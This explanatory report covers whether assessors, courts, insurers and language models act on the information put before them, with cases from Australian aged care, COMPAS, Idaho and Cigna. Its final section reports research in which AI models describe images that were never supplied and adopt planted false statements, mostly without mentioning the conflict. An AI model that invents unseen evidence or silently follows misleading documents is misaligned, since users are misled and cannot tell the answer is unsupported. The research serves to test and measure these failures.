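The assessment collects a lot of information. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) user guide* (2026) is more than 330 pages long. It covers established tests, such as the Geriatric Depression Scale, and separate spaces for the assessor's own notes on cognition, behaviour and psychological state. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs.

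At that hearing, the officials confirmed that the algorithm doesn't use the free-text notes. Julia Atkinson of the health department said that including them was "not practical". She added that the notes were "not in any sense meaningless", because assessors use them afterwards to write a support plan. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or its priority.

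The notes have a declared use, and a good support plan can make the same money go further. But the algorithm sets the funding before the assessor writes the plan. If the notes describe a need that the coded answers miss, the assessor can provide for it only by spending less on something else.

It is harder to establish which of the coded answers count. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national auditor (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, so outsiders could in principle read it as they can read Missouri's. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. The testimony about free text establishes one large category of ignored information,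 but there is no established Australian equivalent of Missouri's 57 questions.

Publishing the full calculation would also help to settle whether combining test scores makes their errors worse. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* counts 11 established tests within the tool and argues that their errors compound when the algorithm combines them. Errors in separate measurements can also partly cancel out, depending on the formula.

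#### What the assessor decides

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, rejects the idea that software has replaced human judgement. According to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026), he told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". This is true of the coded answers, which someone has to choose, often by judgement. It is misleading if "advice" includes the notes or the assessor's view of how much help the person needs, because the notes don't reach the algorithm and the assessor's view can't change the result.

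Atkinson described the assessor's role more narrowly at the Senate hearing. She said the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the entries represent the person accurately. Officials couldn't tell the senators how often assessors had challenged a result.

In an early trial in 2022, with actors playing the older people, assessors could override the algorithm. The government removed that power in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget.

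The department argues that a fixed rule makes decisions more consistent. Greg Pugh, another official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, between 20 and 25 percent of approved packages were at the highest level, but in some areas up to 60 percent were. Differences in age and health between areas might explain part of that gap, but probably not all.

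Consistency is also the best argument for ignoring the notes. Assessors write different amounts in different styles, so a system that took their notes into account would bring back some of the variation the government wanted to remove. But a rule that omits a need omits it in every case, so consistent results aren't necessarily right.

#### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's reply

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. One was to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions.

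The investigation's findings concern openness, oversight and the lack of a remedy. It didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

Review figures don't show how often assessments are wrong. Between November 2025 and the Senate hearing, people made around 800 requests for internal review of assessment decisions. By the hearing, the department had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13 percent. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, which would make 13 percent too high as an estimate for everyone. Reviews can also leave errors uncounted, because many people with wrong results never ask for one and a reviewer may miss an error.

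In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials had also admitted holding no consultation on the final algorithm. As in the US states, the department was using evidence about the questions, or about an earlier way of scoring them, to defend the rule now used to make decisions.

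*Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (The Weekly Times, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman also found that the tool had undermined public confidence in aged care. So collecting a lot of information doesn't guarantee trust, at least once people learn that nobody can act on part of it. However, the finding doesn't show whether people lost confidence for that reason or because they were angry about waiting times or low funding.

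The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing assessors' delegates, who formally make the decisions, to replace the algorithm's result when it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations but not this one. From 11 January 2027, it will instead allow a departmental delegate to accept an assessor's advice that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex needs, and to use another method. Rae called this "importantly different" from an override. The change helps people whose situation the tool can't assess properly, but not those with ordinary needs whose result the assessor thinks is wrong.

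In November 2026, a Senate committee also called for human overrides. Its interim report found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had listed flaws in the tool among the causes of faster decline, along with long waits, rising prices and charges to users. Because there are several causes, neither finding shows how much harm comes from the algorithm, or how much of that harm comes from its ignoring the notes. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

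### COMPAS: 137 answers and a two-factor formula

COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, is a well-known example of a long questionnaire that seems to add little. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined the records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, and a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid contrasted those two factors with the 137 items that COMPAS collects.

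Equal accuracy doesn't show that COMPAS ignored the other 135 items. Two formulas that are each right about 65 people out of 100 could be wrong about completely different people. They would then disagree about 70 of the 100, and the extra items in the longer formula could be the reason for every disagreement. A formula can also use ten items that all reflect a person's criminal record. Each would affect the score, even though together they predict little more than the record itself.

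The comparison therefore suggests that collecting the additional items has almost no value for prediction. An answer to one of these items could still have raised a defendant's score, which would arguably be worse than ignoring the answer.

Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, provided better evidence that most answers don't count. It objected that most of the 137 items belong to a separate assessment of needs, such as treatment for drug use, and that the risk score uses only six inputs. Agencies give the same defence for unscored questions about housework. If Equivant is right, a judge who is impressed by the length of the questionnaire is mistaken about what the risk score is based on. But the company keeps the full formula secret, so outsiders can't confirm its figure as they can confirm Missouri's.

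### How to design an assessment that doesn't mislead

An agency can avoid much of this confusion by marking on the form whether each answer affects eligibility, hours of care, the care plan or only statistics. Some applicants might then exaggerate the answers that earn points. Assessors can check many of those answers by watching the person move around or by asking relatives and doctors, and they would have more time to do so if they had fewer other questions to ask.

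Agencies should also publish the scoring rule, with worked examples and a calculator that lets outsiders reproduce a result. Washington, DC, declined to put the interRAI questionnaire online because of the vendor's copyright, but Missouri published its scoring rule for the same questionnaire. Agencies can publish the results of test cases too, which might have exposed the cerebral palsy error in Arkansas before it reduced anyone's hours.

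Each applicant also needs to see their own score. Legal advocates asked Washington's agency to send the completed assessment and scores whenever it refused or reduced care, and the agency replied that the law didn't require it. A letter showing the points for each answer would let an applicant see whether the assessor made a mistake, or whether the rule gives no points for the help they need most.

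If a question has no declared purpose, the agency should either score it or remove it. Scoring is better when the answer is relevant to the legal standard and nothing else in the score captures it, as with stairs in Missouri, and removal is better when the answer is irrelevant or repeats another. The agency could also ask the planning questions only after approving someone. Refused applicants would then have a shorter interview, but everyone else might need a second visit.

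Assessors should be able to depart from the score if they record a reason. Their notes could then affect the decision without the software having to interpret them. To protect consistency, the agency can publish how often assessors in each area depart from the score, and in which direction. The figures would soon show any return to the old Australian pattern, in which some areas approved far more of the highest packages than others.

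A single override leaves the faulty scoring in place, as Yesil Science objects, but the recorded reasons for overrides can help the agency repair the rule. If assessors keep raising scores for people who can't climb the stairs in their own homes, the agency knows to start scoring the question about stairs.

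## Court rulings and legal duties to consider what was submitted

A court can usually set aside a decision for ignoring relevant information only if a statute, a constitution or a contract required someone to consider that information. The person challenging the decision then has to prove that nobody considered it, which is difficult when the decision-maker says they did.

### Arbitrary decisions in the United States

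US courts can overturn a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the rule before it took effect. It had learned that manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted enough people would leave them attached.

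The agency had a reason to doubt detachable belts, but it had not discussed requiring airbags alone. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. of United States, Inc. v. State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency's cancellation of the rule was arbitrary. It told the agency either to consider the matter further or to keep or amend the rule in line with the agency's own analysis. Four of the nine justices thought the agency's view of the belts was defensible, but they agreed with the majority about the airbags. Rehnquist wrote for the four that "the agency gave no explanation at all."

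Under the case's test, as quoted in Pierce (2026), an agency "must examine the relevant data" and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice. Its decision is normally arbitrary if it relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, or if it "entirely failed to consider" an important aspect of the problem. The words "entirely" and "important" narrow the duty. An agency that receives thousands of comments doesn't have to answer each one, and if it writes a reasoned paragraph on a problem, it is hard to argue that it ignored the problem entirely.

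The Court also refused to accept reasons that the agency's lawyers came up with during the lawsuit. This protects against one kind of post-rationalization, but an official can still make a decision first and write the reasons afterwards, before publishing both.

An agency can satisfy the duty without changing its mind. Rehnquist noted that the agency could still cancel the whole rule if it gave a rational explanation. Bolinder (2026) says courts shouldn't interfere with a decision that seems unwise as long as the agency has explained it and connected it to the purpose of the statute. So a finding that an agency considered the information doesn't show that the information could have changed the result.

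The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should keep applying a strong version of the duty. But a strong duty has a drawback, which the Court described in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah. The review ran to more than 3,600 pages, and a lower court had still found gaps in it. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and said that fear of litigation had led agencies to write ever longer reviews. Its remark supports the theory that organisations collect too much information to protect themselves from blame, although it is the justices' impression and not a measurement.

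### Relevant considerations in Australia

Australian courts look first to the statute that gives an official the power to decide. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v. Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a mining company had an interest in a uranium deposit on land that Aboriginal people were claiming. It had not told the official inquiry exactly where the deposit was, so the inquiry's report understated how much the company would lose. The company later corrected this in submissions to the government. A new minister then approved the land grant, relying on a departmental summary that left out the correction.

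The High Court ruled against the minister. According to *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, a decision fails on this ground only if the decision-maker overlooked something they were "bound to take into account". If the statute doesn't explicitly list these mandatory considerations, a court infers them from its subject matter, scope and purpose. In this case, the minister had to consider the harm to other people, using the latest information the department held.

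A minister doesn't have to read all the papers and may rely on a summary. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister must consider, the minister has failed to consider it. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, a commentary on the case of the same name, describes the minister as having "constructive knowledge" of what the department knew, meaning that the law treated the minister as knowing it too.

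Justice Mason added two limits. A court need not overturn a decision over a factor so insignificant that it could not have materially affected the result. A court should also generally let the decision-maker decide how much weight each factor deserves, unless no reasonable person could have reached the result.

The limit on insignificant factors resembles the test for used information, but it concerns a hypothetical decision. Information that a decision-maker never saw had no influence on the actual decision, however important it was, so the court has to ask whether a decision-maker who had seen it might have decided differently.

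An automated rule can't take a mandatory factor into account if it has no input for that factor. Such a rule can still be lawful in Australia, because the statute may also prescribe the calculation, as it might for the aged care algorithm. If it does, a court hearing a challenge has to decide whether the statute requires anything beyond the calculation.

### What counts as proof of consideration

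Courts in both countries ask whether the decision-maker considered a matter, but rarely how much weight it received, so the decision-maker's own statement that they considered it is valuable evidence. In *Hackett v. Barnhart* (2005), a dispute over disability benefits, a US appeals court said its general practice was to "take a lower tribunal at its word" when it says it has considered something. A statement that the judge reviewed the whole record can therefore be enough, even though a judge who had only skimmed half of it could write the same statement.

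US courts also limit attempts to check whether officials considered the evidence. In 1936, the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to livestock market charges set by a Secretary of Agriculture who had allegedly neither heard nor read the evidence. The Court said that "the one who decides must hear," though assistants could sift and analyse the material. By the time the dispute returned in 1941, lawyers had questioned the Secretary under oath about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because courts shouldn't probe the mental processes of an official any more than those of a judge.

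Courts make exceptions when there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question since taking office, and that officials had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the official reason was contrived. Without those records, the Court might well have accepted the written explanation.

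Australian judges have sometimes looked more closely at whether submissions were considered. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia reviewed a minister's ban on building a bridge, which he had imposed to protect an Aboriginal heritage site. The submissions included sealed envelopes containing descriptions of beliefs that only women were allowed to know. The minister, a man, left them for a female adviser to read. The court held that the statute required him to consider the submissions personally, through an "active intellectual process", and that he had not done so.

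The time available can be evidence too. In *Carrascalao v. Minister for Immigration* (2017), the same court overturned two visa cancellations because the minister had at most 43 minutes for both cases, which the judges inferred was too short for the thought the law required. A longer interval, however, doesn't show that someone read the file. In 2022 the High Court confirmed that officials in such cases must read, understand and evaluate what people submit, but warned judges not to use this duty to substitute their own view of the merits.

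### Idaho's budget tool

People affected by an automated decision have less need to rely on someone's assurance that everything was considered, because a court can order the release of the software's inputs and calculations. A lawsuit over home care in Idaho shows how much examining them can reveal.

Idaho gave about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for help at home or in the community. An assessor visited each person, filled in a six-page inventory and entered the answers into a program. The program started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one participant, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before making further adjustments.

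People sued after the state cut their budgets, and an early dispute was over the letters announcing the cuts. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes Judge B. Lynn Winmill's finding that the letter listed factors that might have affected a budget but did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected" each one, so people could not tell from it why their own budgets had been cut.

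In 2016, Judge Winmill ruled on the tool itself in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. He found it so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The state had collected 3,512 past records to build the tool, but many had errors, unmatched identity numbers or missing data, and the software could use only 733. (The judge put the unused share at 66 percent, but these figures give 79 percent.) As a result, one region was substantially underrepresented. The state argued that the remaining sample was statistically sufficient. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested that there were unknown ones too and that quality control was poor.

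The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little money, but the state had never checked how many budgets were actually insufficient. Before the state abolished a stage at which a person reconsidered the tool's figure, reviewers at that stage increased 62 percent of the budgets they saw. Like the Australian review figures, this isn't an error rate for the whole programme.

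Appeals were a poor substitute. Part of each budget depended on a 20-page booklet of questions about skills and behaviour. Assessors copied the scores by hand onto three worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but couldn't copy the questions or use it at a hearing, because the publisher worried about its copyright and about people learning the answers. Winmill held that these limits made errors impossible to prove and ordered the state to let people present the relevant pages.

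As in Arkansas, the claimants won on unfair procedure, and the ruling doesn't establish a general right to have an algorithm count every relevant fact. But Winmill also required the state to improve the tool and test it regularly. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the 2016 settlement required a new system, but Idaho still had no fair replacement by 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. In the meantime the state considered another assessment whose publisher also kept its manual from Medicaid recipients. A magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports.

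### European rules on collecting data and explaining decisions

European Union law instead restricts what organisations may collect. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to the French railway company SNCF, which made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying a ticket. The court held that a railway doesn't need to know a customer's title to sell them a ticket.

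An agency that asked 250 questions but used only 57 in its scoring would have to justify the rest by a different purpose, such as planning care. Because the minimisation principle also requires data to be "adequate", an organisation can breach it by collecting too little for a sound decision. But the principle governs what an organisation holds, and does not guarantee that a decision will take account of everything the organisation was allowed to collect.

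The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies can try to avoid these rules by adding a human step. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the lending decisions. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The test is how much the score influences the outcome, and a bank can't settle that by stating that an employee considered the whole application.

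*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned what a company must disclose about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, including which of their data the company used and how. Sending them a complex formula would not be enough, because they couldn't understand it. The court suggested that the company could explain how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result, which is close to telling the person how much the decision depended on each input.

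If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. If the explanation is accurate, someone could compare it with that copy to find out what the company collected but didn't use.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk AI systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. It would also let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting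 their data, which could affect people gathering evidence for a lawsuit. It would keep the minimisation principle and the right to information about the logic of automated decisions.

### Cigna's unopened files

Private insurers aren't subject to the duties that bind government agencies, but contracts and state laws can impose similar ones. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The usual review could cost the insurer Cigna a few hundred dollars per claim, so the company had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on a list of those that justified the procedure. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a company doctor for rejection, and doctors could sign these rejections in batches.

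At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections would take the doctors a combined 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours' work at that speed. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it estimated would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Until then, it had approved every claim for the test, also without looking at the file.

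Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was among those refused, for a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The file could change the outcome only when the person reading it applied a sensible standard.

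Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject claims*, the company said that PxDx refusals were about 1 percent of its claims and that the software simply matched codes. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." The term matters little here, because a simple matching rule can leave out a patient's file just as a complex model can.

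The company makes a more substantial defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It says that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate and that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. It also says that they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence, and that patients could submit more information on appeal. If this is right, the doctors considered some information about each claim, but not necessarily the patient's full record. The defence is strongest when nothing in the record could justify the procedure, and weaker for a procedure like van Terheyden's blood test.

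#### The lawsuit so far

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered whether a doctor's approval was enough to meet the terms of Cigna's insurance plans. Customers said the plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used its algorithm. Drozd held that this reading contradicted the plan's wording, and that it isn't enough that a doctor "pushes the button" if an algorithm makes the decision. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume the customers' allegations were true, so he didn't find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way.

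Cigna won other parts of the ruling. It produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six customers, since those three had not received the separate letter that goes with a PxDx refusal. They suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the system, but they had no evidence and so couldn't challenge it. Drozd also dismissed all six customers' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that proving an algorithm handled a claim can be difficult.

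Another customer left the case in August 2026, so two remained. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed that arguments over whether the case can cover other customers continue until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut shares the documents and witnesses.

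This power to compel evidence is the main advantage of using lawsuits to find out what a decision-maker ignored. Idaho's analyst had to explain under oath what happened to the missing records, and Cigna's staff have to answer questions the company declined to answer for reporters. But the public may see little of the Cigna material, because in 2025 the court approved a protective order for confidential documents. A settlement could also end the case without any finding about what the doctors read.

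Even a full set of rulings wouldn't show how common the practice is. People sue only if they can find a lawyer and suspect that someone ignored their information, so undisputed decisions rarely reach a court. Appeals within a company have the same problem. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. According to a congressional committee chair's letter reported by ProPublica, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people covered by the public Medicare programme, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't show how many of the refusals that patients accepted would have changed if a doctor had opened the file.

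## Experiments that change what a model has retrieved

A researcher can test whether a document affects a language model's answer by asking the same question several times and changing only the documents that come with it. The researcher can remove a document, replace it with another, or alter it so that it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the answer changes more often than it does between identical reruns, the document had an effect. A court can't do the equivalent with Cigna's doctors, which would mean having them decide the same claims again with the patients' files open.

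An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the document may have supported the answer the model would have given without it, as with the question about Germany's capital. The experiments differ mainly in how well they rule this out.

### Removing the passage or image

The simplest test is to ask a model about a text without giving it the text. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a language model answered 44.1 percent of questions about literary works correctly this way. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,266 test questions about wine, flags about half of them as answerable without the source material. Every model configuration in the study scored 27 to 40 percentage points higher on those questions than on the rest. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model reads its documents.

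To measure how much the documents contribute, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, runs each question under four conditions. The model gets no documents, a long text that contains the evidence, passages chosen by a search component, or only the passages known to be relevant. For either of the two middle conditions:

recovered share = (score with the documents − score with none) / (score with only the relevant passages − score with none)

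Suppose two systems both gain 0.30 from their documents, but the relevant passages alone would have added 0.40 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The first system recovered 75 percent of its possible gain and the second recovered 37.5 percent. The measure is meaningless when the relevant passages add nothing, as can happen when the model already answers well without them. It also applies to groups of questions and can't be used to determine what caused any single answer.

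The most striking results from removal tests come from vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5 percent of 1,042 questions about microscope images correctly with the images and 43.8 percent without them.

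The models often described the missing pictures in detail. Asadi and colleagues call this a *mirage*. On a separate set of 200 questions sent without images, the models they tested did this more than 60 percent of the time on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A test that removes the evidence and tells the model so can therefore underestimate how well the model does without it.

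Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers, so this result is better evidence about the benchmark than about how medical AI systems use X-rays.

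Other benchmarks give very different results. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40 to 69 percent of ordinary questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9 percent without it. Models in *HumanVQA* (2026) answered 57 to 94 percent correctly with the image and 49 to 60 percent without it.

A model's score without the image should also be compared with chance. Several models in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) scored 50 percent without images because they answered "no" to every question, and "no" was right half the time. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images made no difference on one task because all three models scored zero even with them. On another task, a model scored 100 percent without images because the fixed layout of the answer options revealed the answers.

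Even a real score without the image shows only that the model didn't need it, and the model might still use the image when given one. Replacing the image is a better test. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave models a blank image, a picture from an unrelated field, or the wrong picture of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray. Standard models gave unsupported answers in 45 to 88 percent of these cases, without noting the problem or describing what the picture really showed.

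Ahmed and colleagues trace this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer. They show that a model that makes the best possible use of the question but ignores the image pays only this penalty:

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question and image)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and the image determines the answer, ignoring the image leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per question. If 90 percent of the answers are "yes", ignoring it leaves only 0.47 bits, so training does less to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer when it is given one.

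Benchmark designers now use removal tests to filter their questions. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, dropped any question that at least two of three models got right without the file. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models could answer without the image, which left 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions. GPT-5.1 got 15.4 percent of those right with the images, worse than random guessing among five options. That figure isn't a fair measure of its vision, because the filter keeps questions that had already misled the model.

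### Contradicting what the model knows

When a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, an experimenter can tell which of the two an answer came from. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gives the example of an obscure film, *Supercock*, directed by Gus Trikonis. The experimenter first asks the model who directed it without any help, then repeats the question with the sentence "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" placed before it. If the model now answers "David Nutter", the sentence determined the answer, but if it still answers "Gus Trikonis", it relied on its own knowledge.

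If the sentence had named Trikonis, the model would have given the same answer whether or not it used the sentence. Most documents in ordinary use have this problem because they repeat facts that a well-trained model can already give without them. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) avoids it by making two copies of a passage that differ only in one invented name, date or number. If the model's answer for each copy matches the invented value in that copy, the answers came from the passages. If both copies produce the same answer, the altered fact had no effect.

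A document that agrees with a model can still be useful. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly which texts each one had seen. Retrieving texts from a model's own training data provided 72 to 92 percent of the improvement that new texts did. A document can therefore help a model give an answer even when its training data already contained the necessary material.

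#### From 2021 to current models

Early results seemed to conflict. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and found that models kept their own answer about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used newly written passages that supported the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the swapped passages being less believable, because their other details still fit the original name. The two studies also used models from different periods, so this may not account for the whole gap. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), ClashEval (2024) made the test more realistic by altering the answers in web documents.

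Current models usually follow a single contradicting statement. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, putting one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent.

Models that followed the false sentence had not necessarily lost their own answers. In a further experiment, the models almost always followed it when told to answer only from the document, but did so between 6 and 71 percent of the time when told to use their own knowledge. At least some models had evidently treated the sentence as a premise they were meant to accept. A user who pastes in a document and asks a question may want an answer that accepts what the document says, or may want to know that the document is wrong.

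Luo, Rath and colleagues used longer and more convincing documents in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026). They selected 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models could answer reliably. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting the most plausible wrong answer. Overall, the five models adopted the wrong answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer more often than the other three.

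Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer, though some, most noticeably Gemini and Qwen, mentioned it and still adopted the document's answer. A user can at least investigate a conflict that the model mentions. If the model adopts the document's answer without mentioning the conflict, the user can't tell that it would have answered differently without the document.

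### What makes a model keep its own answer

The result depends partly on how well the model knows the fact. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of this, assuming that models saw popular subjects more often in training. In this version, the model first gave its own answer and then received a message that a new source disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer 84.6 percent of the time for the least popular subjects and 53.8 percent for the most popular. All five models showed the same tendency.

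Models also seem to resist a false sentence more when they have already answered. In the two-step version, Claude followed the false sentence 85.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 percent, compared with more than 98 percent when they saw it straight away. But the follow-up message also told the models there was a disagreement, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole drop.

Models are also more likely to reject a document if its content is implausible. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, models resisted false documents most often on FaithEval, a benchmark whose documents contradict common sense or widely accepted facts. They adopted the false answer most often on the psychology questions, and mentioned the conflict least often there too. So a model's resistance to absurd documents is a poor guide to how it will treat a plausible but false one.

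The document's position in a long input can matter too, though less than it once did. Xia cites 2024 research showing that models use evidence less well in some positions than in others. But in *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini retrieved facts equally well from the beginning, middle and end of inputs containing up to 100 facts.

Shortening a long input can remove evidence as well as distractions. In Xia's controlled tests, five smaller models with downloadable weights recovered less of the possible gain when the evidence was inside a long text than when they received it alone. But on more realistic questions that required combining several facts, the same models did better with the full text than with the passages a search component had picked out.

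Both studies test whether a model can find a fact, but neither uses a fact that contradicts the model's answer from memory. They therefore don't show whether a model is more likely to disregard a contradicting document in the middle of a long input.

### When disregarding a document is right

A model that always followed its documents would repeat every error in them. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models passages containing a planted false name and told them they could decline to answer. Of the 2,350 answers they gave anyway, 59.6 percent repeated the false name, 36.2 percent were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3 percent were correct answers from memory.

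*Don't Pick a Winner* cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which about 70 percent of the passages from a commercial search engine didn't contain the answer. When the model's own answer conflicted with the documents, the model was right 47.4 percent of the time, so always trusting either one would have produced an error in about half of the conflicts.

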